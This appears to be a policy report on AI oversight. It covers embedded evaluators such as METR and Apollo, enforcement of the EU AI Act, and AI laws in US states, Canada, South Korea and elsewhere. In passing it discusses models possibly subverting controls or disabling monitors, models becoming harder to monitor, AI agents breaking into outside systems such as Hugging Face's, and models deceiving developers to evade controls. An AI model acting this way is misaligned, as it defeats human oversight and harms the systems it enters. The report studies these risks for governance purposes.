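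On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This comes close to an audit in the strict sense, because METR compared evidence with a criterion the company had set for itself. METR also reports, in its assessment of Anthropic's research, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If evaluators with this much access can't determine whether a company crossed its own threshold, the company should probably define the threshold more precisely.

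In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or falsify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way forward, in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to refute them.

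Apollo's pilot at OpenAI works this way. One of its four claims is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single record of a model disabling its monitor would refute this, but a search that found no such attempts would support the claim only for the activity recorded. Another claim, that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, is much harder to test because evaluators would have to agree on what counts as an incentive. Even so, a claim that evaluators can partly test is better than a general assurance that a model is safe.

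### Are weak audits worse than none?

A weak audit does harm if people rely on it and stop making better checks. Suppose 100 hiring tools are on sale and 20 of them discriminate. Without audits, employers test the tools themselves and catch half of the bad ones, so 10 remain in use. Now suppose an auditor examines all 100 and catches a quarter of the bad ones, leaving 15. If employers trust the auditor and stop testing, all 15 stay in use, five more than without the audit. If they keep testing and still catch half, only seven or eight remain. The weak audit helps if employers catch more than a third of the bad tools the auditor missed. They would probably catch less than half of these, since the auditor will already have removed the most obvious cases.

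In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against embedded evaluators. He writes that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. Gyges finds Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors so misleading that it looks to him like an attempt to evade oversight. Embedded evaluators might lead legislators to decide that they no longer need a public supervisor, which would be a better check.

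In May 2026, months before its staff moved in, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is good evidence against the charge that METR is captive, since a captive evaluator would be unlikely to have published that. It does not resolve the point about authority, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, could not order the company it reviewed to act on its findings.

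Defenders can also argue that people can correct a weak audit if it is public. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in New York because employers had to post their audits online. Evaluators can also discourage misplaced trust by stating what they did not check. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and plans to document its working conditions under a published standard for evaluators.

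There is little sign that New York's audits have displaced better checks, since so few people see them and discrimination law still applies. The risk of displacement is greater with advanced AI models, because hardly anyone besides the auditors can check them. METR's findings are useful evidence for a supervisor, but legislators should not treat them as a reason to do without one.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators would be much closer to bank examiners if a public body paid them and could compel companies to admit them.

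## Enforcement of the AI Act: powers, capacity and first actions

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to compel AI companies to give it access to their general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Its first known actions have been limited to asking questions.

### Who supervises whom

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, and many of these authorities are existing bodies. Product inspectors check the AI in lifts and medical devices, financial supervisors check credit scoring by banks, and data protection authorities normally check systems for the police, border control and the courts. Each member state chooses an authority for hiring software.

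The AI Office supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. Its powers over certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, also date from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. These powers cover the company that made the system but not its unrelated customers. If an employer ranks applicants with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer, although both would be examining the same ranking. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

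### From a question to a fine

The table lists the powers from the mildest to the most severe. For models, the order follows *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

| Power | National authority, over an AI system | AI Office, over a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Documents needed to judge compliance | Documents and information, sometimes after informal talks (Article 91) |
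| Access | Technical documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code (Article 74) | The model itself, including its source code and parameters (Article 92) |
| Own evaluation | If it suspects that the system presents a risk (Article 79) | If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92) |
| Corrective order | Correction within 15 working days at most | Compliance, or measures against a serious systemic risk (Article 93) |
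| Removal from the market | Withdrawal, recall or a provisional ban | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) |
| Fine | Up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

An authority does not have to go through every step. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to the very first question.

The AI Office has the national authorities' powers over the AI systems it supervises, and some more detailed ones that the European Parliament and Council added in the Omnibus. It can ask for information by "simple request", which the company may ignore but may not answer falsely, or by a formal decision, which the company must obey. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The articles on general-purpose models contain no power of entry. The omission probably makes little difference for now, since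 the leading developers do most of their testing outside the EU.

The ceilings for fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Ceiling (amount or share of worldwide annual turnover) |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Most duties for high-risk systems, and disclosure duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Wrong, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
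| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure normally applies, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes for models. For AI systems, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. If a CV-sorting company skips its bias checks, it can therefore be fined at most €300,000 if it is small or medium-sized with a turnover of €10 million, and at most €60 million if it is large with a turnover of €2 billion. The Omnibus extended the lower figure to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices.

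The Act's list of duties that carry the 3% fine covers most duties of providers and deployers but omits Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. National law must set the penalty for failing to report, and countries may choose different ones. The AI Office, however, can impose the 3% fine for a breach of any provision that applies to the systems it supervises. Two competing providers could therefore hide the same kind of incident and face different maximum fines, depending on who supervises them.

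The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to force a company to do something, such as open its records to an inspection. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, so a company that takes in €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day it refuses.

### When an authority can demand source code

A national authority can demand the source code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and has either exhausted the tests and checks it can make from the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The authority must give reasons for the demand and keep the code confidential.

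These conditions hinder an inspector of CV-sorting software very little. The code would show how the company trained the model and perhaps that the software gives extra weight to certain universities, but most of what the model learned is in its parameters. Running 1,000 test CVs through the software would usually reveal more about bias than reading the code.

The rules for general-purpose models are broader. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires access to suit the aim of the evaluation, but does not make source code a last resort. The Commission can also ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which is a sensible precaution because a company that knew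 the test questions could train the model to answer them.

### Procedure and the comments on it

Regulation 2026/1755 also sets out how the Commission must run a case that could end in a fine. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed, but only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

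The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, had commented on the draft of that regulation in April. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) welcomed the access powers but objected that outside experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest. The final text requires a declaration. Uuk also proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because few others are qualified, and then excluding anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. The Commission instead considers recent contracts case by case, which is more flexible but leaves more room for argument about who is independent.

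Two other objections still apply. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, only before it opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, and it is hard to see a reason for it, since new dangers can emerge during an investigation. The Commission could still use its ordinary powers under Article 93. Uuk also pointed out that the Act mentions daily penalties for model providers without setting grounds or a maximum. The Omnibus has since set both for AI systems, so the AI Office can now impose daily penalties more easily on the provider of a chatbot than on the provider of its underlying model.

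On 12 October, the Commission published a draft of a second regulation for comment, covering the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. The office normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Under the draft, each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. For example, if a breach ended in January 2028, the office would normally have until January 2033 to fine the company, but taking one of those steps in 2032 would give it up to five more years.

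The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, broadly supports these time limits and the rules on access to the file. It asks for equal treatment of the parties' deadlines and better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Uuk made a similar point about models in April. The point is strong, because if the CV-sorting company complains about the firm whose language model it uses, that firm could raise its prices or cut off access. Few companies will complain unless the Commission promises to keep their names confidential.

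### Who is there to enforce the rules

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* found that many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Denmark passed its law in May 2025, and Italy followed in September, naming its digital and cybersecurity agencies. Naming an authority is quick, but it takes years to train an inspector who can recalculate a bias test. The number of people who can do such work matters more than the number of countries that have notified Brussels of their authorities, and few authorities publish how many they have.

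The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). METR's team inside Anthropic has six. With six people at each company, the whole unit could cover six companies, leaving about four people for everything else. The AI Office can recruit outside experts for evaluations and recover the costs of enforcement from operators of AI systems that break the rules. The Omnibus says that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure, so the funding is not guaranteed.

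Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. He spoke less than two months after the powers began, which is early to judge enforcement, but later events make his criticism of the working methods harder to dismiss.

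### The first actions

In August the Commission approached more than 30 companies about copyright and training-data summaries. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins by AI agents. On 17 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had immediately disputed whether the Act covers tests on unreleased models.

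According to Uuk, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, since a company that cannot monitor its models may not notice another break-in.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters repeated, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, added on 6 December that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So at that point the Commission had not opened a formal case, and nobody had accused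 either company of a specific breach.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research, rather than as breaches in themselves. This seems the most promising approach, at least for models the companies later released, because their risk assessments for those models should cover what the models did in testing.

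Timing is another obstacle to a fine, because OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July and the article on fines applied only from 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor risk assessment had continued after 2 August. It would also have to show that OpenAI acted intentionally or negligently.

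A formal case could be useful even without a fine. The Commission would have to state what it thinks the Act requires during testing, and the company could challenge that interpretation in the EU's Court of Justice. All other developers would then know their obligations.

### Taking the provider's word

In November the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, which two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions by using its full range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines.

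They are right about the declarations. The provider chooses its own risk levels, and it is the one who knows how much computing power it used in training, which largely determines whether the strictest duties apply. There are also no harmonised standards to measure its report against. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research service.

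Forty people can't repeat every test and don't need to. The Code of Practice already requires signatories to include random samples from their evaluations in their reports. The AI Office could pick one important claim from each report, such as the share of attacks a model resists, and repeat that test with full access. If companies didn't know which claim it would pick, they would have to be careful with all of them. Checking computing power is harder because the evidence is in the provider's own records and those of the data centres it uses.

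### Was the delay justified?

Supporters of postponing the high-risk rules argue that nobody can fairly be expected to meet or check a duty that is still undefined. The Omnibus gives this as the official reason, and adds that the benefits of keeping the original date did not justify the extra cost to companies. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's study also warned that the law could fragment across countries. One country's authority might accept a ratio of 0.7 between women's and men's shortlisting rates while another demanded 0.8, and a provider selling in both countries would learn of the difference only when ordered to correct its software.

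Civil society groups were already organising against a delay by July 2025, when the 5Rights Foundation published its *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Critics argue that a delay rewards those who were not ready. Standards bodies and governments missed their deadlines, but the delay harms people who were not at fault. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors saved. Applicants for jobs and loans must wait another 16 months for protection, and much longer if the software used to assess them falls under the exemption for older systems.

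The critics' case has limits. Equality and data protection law applied all along, so people always had some protection. And if the rules had taken effect on time in a country without a working authority, a company that ignored them would have faced little risk of enforcement.

But the supporters' argument does not justify postponing everything. The Act never made standards a condition of compliance, and several duties hardly need them. Without a European standard, a provider can still register its system, keep logs and record where its data came from, and an employer can still tell applicants that software is ranking them. The argument is much stronger for the duties that require "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data. The legislators could have started the simple duties in 2026 and postponed the rest, which would have given authorities some easy cases to learn from.

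They also chose fixed dates. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if most standards are still missing in autumn 2027, companies could make the same case for another delay. The Commission could weaken that case by writing common specifications before then.

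### What a harmed person can do

Suppose a woman applies for a job in 2028, the employer's software ranks her near the bottom, and she suspects bias. The employer is required to tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about her. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

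A useful answer would tell the applicant that the software gave her a low score mainly because of a four-year gap in her employment, and that no recruiter read her CV. She doesn't get the code or the other applicants' scores, so she can't tell whether men with similar gaps did better. She also depends on the employer for the explanation, and the employer may know little about how the software produced the score. If the software falls under the exemption for older systems, Article 86 does not seem to apply. Data protection law gives her a separate right to an explanation, but only if the decision was essentially automated.

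Her next option is to complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 gives this right to anyone who has grounds to think that someone has breached the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but she has no right to an investigation, and the authority cannot award her compensation. The AI Office can also act on such complaints about the systems it supervises. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for complaints only from companies that build on them, so members of the public have no equivalent right.

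An equality body might help her more. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider if necessary. The body could obtain the bias tests she cannot see. If these suggest discrimination, she can sue the employer under equality law. Once she has established facts that point to discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. This is her best chance of compensation, though it depends on the equality body having the time and skill to read the file.

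Product liability will not help her, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or lost earnings on their own. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data.

EU product liability law can help a passenger who loses two fingers because the software in a lift door failed to recognise a glove. The passenger normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act's robustness requirement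 could therefore decide the case, and the passenger's best evidence may be the technical documentation that the manufacturer wrote for inspectors.

The Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue those at fault for harm from AI, including discrimination, but dropped it in 2025. Voss complains that the Commission has neglected liability since the start of its term, and other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to fill gaps in the Act.

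## Other legal routes from guidance to duty

The EU made its guidance binding through one long statute, with its own standards, assessors and authorities. Other governments have tried shorter routes, which differ mainly in who checks compliance and what evidence the duty produces.

| Route | Case | Who checks | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour: a company that follows a voluntary framework gets protection from liability | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, repealed before it took effect | The state's attorney general, if a dispute arises | Records that the company keeps to defend itself |
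| Disclosure: a company must publish its own safety policy, keep to it and report incidents | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | State officials, and anyone who reads the published documents | Public policies and model reports; confidential incident reports |
| Public-sector rules: a government binds its own agencies | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The agency itself, with expert reviewers for riskier systems | Published impact assessments |
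| Framework act with light sanctions: a statute sets broad duties, with details in decrees and small fines | South Korea's AI Basic Act | The science ministry | Notices to users, labels on AI content, and company files |

### Colorado's safe harbour

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not set a pass mark or certify anyone. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", for example, a company evaluates its system for bias and documents the results.

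Colorado gave the NIST framework legal weight in May 2024. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that carried out specified measures, such as a risk management programme and impact assessments for deployers, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could still have tried to rebut that presumption. Vote Smart's *SB 24-205* describes these practices as closely aligned with the NIST framework. Companies would also have had an affirmative defence, which they would have had to prove, if they complied with a recognised risk framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations.

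A company selling CV-sorting software would therefore have had good reason to keep dated records of its bias tests, even if no inspector ever asked for them. But outsiders would rarely have seen those records, and the company could have carefully documented a poor shortlisting ratio and still argued that it had followed NIST's advice.

Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so this approach was never tested. The state had already postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

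The replacement contains no safe harbour. It also drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. They may well do so when someone sues them for discrimination, but a court could give the framework as much or as little weight as it liked. (Texas does have a safe harbour in force. Since January 2026, a company there that finds its own violation through internal review can avoid liability if it substantially follows NIST's guidance.)

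Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell applicants that they use software to help decide about them. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, an employer must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone with authority to overrule the decision who does not simply defer to the software. The law covers software that ranks applicants if the ranking affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It therefore covers an employer that gives the ranking 40% of the weight, although New York City's hiring law might not.

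Colorado's new law requires developers and employers to keep records for at least three years, including the software version where relevant. The attorney general can use these records to check whether a rejected applicant received a notice, which is much easier than deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But the duty is easier to audit partly because the law requires less. It does not require anyone to test for bias, so a company can comply in full without knowing whether its software discriminates.

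Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first year, which will not pay for many investigations. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought, so the public can see whether it is enforcing the law.

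### Safety policies in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's usual threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

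These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Most importantly, they must follow their own framework, and the attorney general can sue if they don't. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law thus makes a developer's own framework binding, without legislators having to decide which tests a model should pass.

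New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and model reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. A $500 million revenue threshold replaced one based on computing costs, according to the National Law Review. The figures below come mainly from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

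| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

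New York's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Even $30 million would be small for a company with billions in revenue, so the amended penalties probably matter less than the bad publicity they would bring.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, although New York's deadline looks much stricter than California's. In California, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Given that definition, officials unsurprisingly did not count the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt.

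The required reports can contain little detail. New York requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a root cause analysis from its signatories. California does better than the EU on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers there must give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, according to the bill text published by Sidley. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's duties cover unreleased models.

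### Attempts to override the states

The White House issued an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order cannot repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the RAISE Act as in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal standard.

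In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would suspend certain state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would suspend laws "targeting the development of AI models" and instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. California's and New York's laws target model development, but Colorado's would probably survive because it concerns how companies use software to make decisions about people.

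In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further, overriding state AI laws but also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. That would replace disclosure with something closer to licensing. A milder outcome is possible in New York, where the new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as Davis Polk notes, so a developer might need to file only one report.

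### What outsiders can verify from disclosures

Brookings presents the case for California's approach of starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need. This approach makes sense when nobody knows how to write a good technical limit, but it works only if the disclosures contain evidence that outsiders can check.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, when it changed the text, and whether its report on a new model covers the tests promised in the framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used public documents to allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

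The Midas Project could make a specific legal accusation without inside access, which would have been impossible when safety policies were only voluntary. But it could not settle the matter, which depended on how autonomous the model was and what a sentence written by OpenAI meant. OpenAI also held most of the evidence. Unlike a regulator, an outsider could not demand that evidence and could only read the company's account of it.

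The law may also encourage vaguer promises, because the attorney general can enforce a promise to delay any model that passes a named test much more easily than a promise of "appropriate evaluations". The EU's Code limits this problem by requiring measurable risk levels. In California, researchers could check whether the law is weakening the evidence it was supposed to create by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026 and counting how many specific commitments have disappeared.

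Outsiders can verify almost nothing about incidents. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information from 2027. As with the EU's reports, the state could safely publish at least the dates and the companies' names. If the first summary lists no incidents for 2026, readers will know that the year's break-ins fell outside the definition of an incident, but not whether a company failed to report something else.

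Disclosure duties therefore produce good public evidence of what a company promised but weak evidence of what it did. Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence, but neither law requires companies to give them access.

### Canada's rules for its own departments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had a year to comply. It applies when a department uses software to make, or help make, an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a visa. Before using the software, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and publish the result. Riskier systems need expert review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

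The questionnaire expresses a system's risk as a percentage of the maximum score, with level III starting above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%. A system that scores 55% then falls to about 47% and drops to level II, where it may make decisions without human involvement. The department answers the questions itself, so a few generous answers about its safeguards can remove the most important safeguard, human involvement in the decision.

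Evidence on compliance is patchy. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all in the federal government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. The Treasury Board, which issued the directive, replied that an assessment is necessary only in certain circumstances, for example when a tool helps to make a decision about a client and is new or has changed since April 2020. The other 285 tools therefore did not necessarily break the rules. A chatbot that answers questions about office hours, for instance, needs no assessment. As with the missing hiring audits in New York City, outsiders could not tell whether a tool was exempt or a department had neglected its duty.

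The government published its own register of about 400 AI systems in November 2025. Researchers can now compare the register with the published assessments and ask departments to explain the gaps. This would be easier if every entry stated whether the directive applied and why.

The directive carries no fines. The Treasury Board can put pressure on a department's managers, but those managers are colleagues in the same government and may be using AI to meet ministers' targets. A person who loses a benefit can ask a court to review the decision, and a missing assessment might help their case. But the directive has required departments to publish assessments since 2020, whereas the EU will not require public bodies to carry out rights assessments until December 2027. A government can bind its own staff quickly because it does not need to persuade companies or pass a statute.

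### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it lists sensitive uses, including hiring and loan decisions, which it calls "high-impact" AI. Providers of such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they did. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must label generated content. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

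The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with at least €15 million for most high-risk duties in the EU. It applies to only a few breaches, such as failing to notify users or ignoring an order from the science ministry. The ministry therefore cannot fine a company for poor risk management without first ordering it to improve. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, so it will not impose fines before January 2027. During that period, it has said it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

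A fine of that size will not deter a large company, although an order to stop breaking the law might. Korea's sequence still has an advantage over the EU's, because Korea started the duties and delayed the fines, while the EU delayed the duties themselves. Korean companies are already supposed to be writing notices and keeping files, so the ministry can learn which requirements are unclear before it punishes anyone. But without investigations or fines, there is not yet a public record of how many companies comply.

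Korea's Basic Act and its decree also create no channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The only Korean reporting provision in the paper's data is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which companies should report "immediately" but face no stated consequence if they don't. A draft notice for developers of the largest models was out for consultation in the summer and may partly fill the gap.

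### Twenty jurisdictions and 78 absences

That study covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks, and extracted the provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

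When the researchers completed a search and found no relevant provision, they recorded a "confirmed absence". If they could not complete the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. This distinguishes a country without a rule from one that nobody has examined, which ordinary lists of AI laws do not do. Schwab and colleagues stress that a confirmed absence does not prove that no such rule exists anywhere in a country's law.

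Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were provisions that require or recommend some kind of reporting, and 78 were confirmed absences of such a provision. Since there are only 20 jurisdictions, the absences presumably refer mostly to separate documents, some of which had no reason to discuss incidents. The count by jurisdiction is more informative. Ten of the 20 have no reporting duty of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are bound by EU law.

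Schwab and colleagues checked whether each of the 27 provisions specifies a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen specify no consequence. Only three specify both a deadline and a consequence, two of them in the EU's AI Act and the third in a Brazilian rule for courts that use generative AI. Outside the EU, no AI provider in the sample is currently legally required to report serious incidents.

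Some countries use existing reporting rules, written for other purposes, to cover AI incidents. India's cybersecurity agency, for example, requires organisations to report AI-assisted attacks within six hours. This approach is quick to set up, but the older rules may not apply when an AI system harms people without causing a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment.

The study is somewhat biased towards the EU because its categories come partly from the AI Act. It also leaves out duties to report near misses, and it records what documents require rather than what people do. The last limit matters in countries like Japan, where an expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A rule that looks weak on paper may therefore work there even if a stricter rule fails elsewhere.

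The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of the countries were better at setting up institutions than at verifying compliance.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Incident reporting is a good place to start, because a government that already names a body to receive reports mainly needs to add a clear trigger, a deadline and a penalty.
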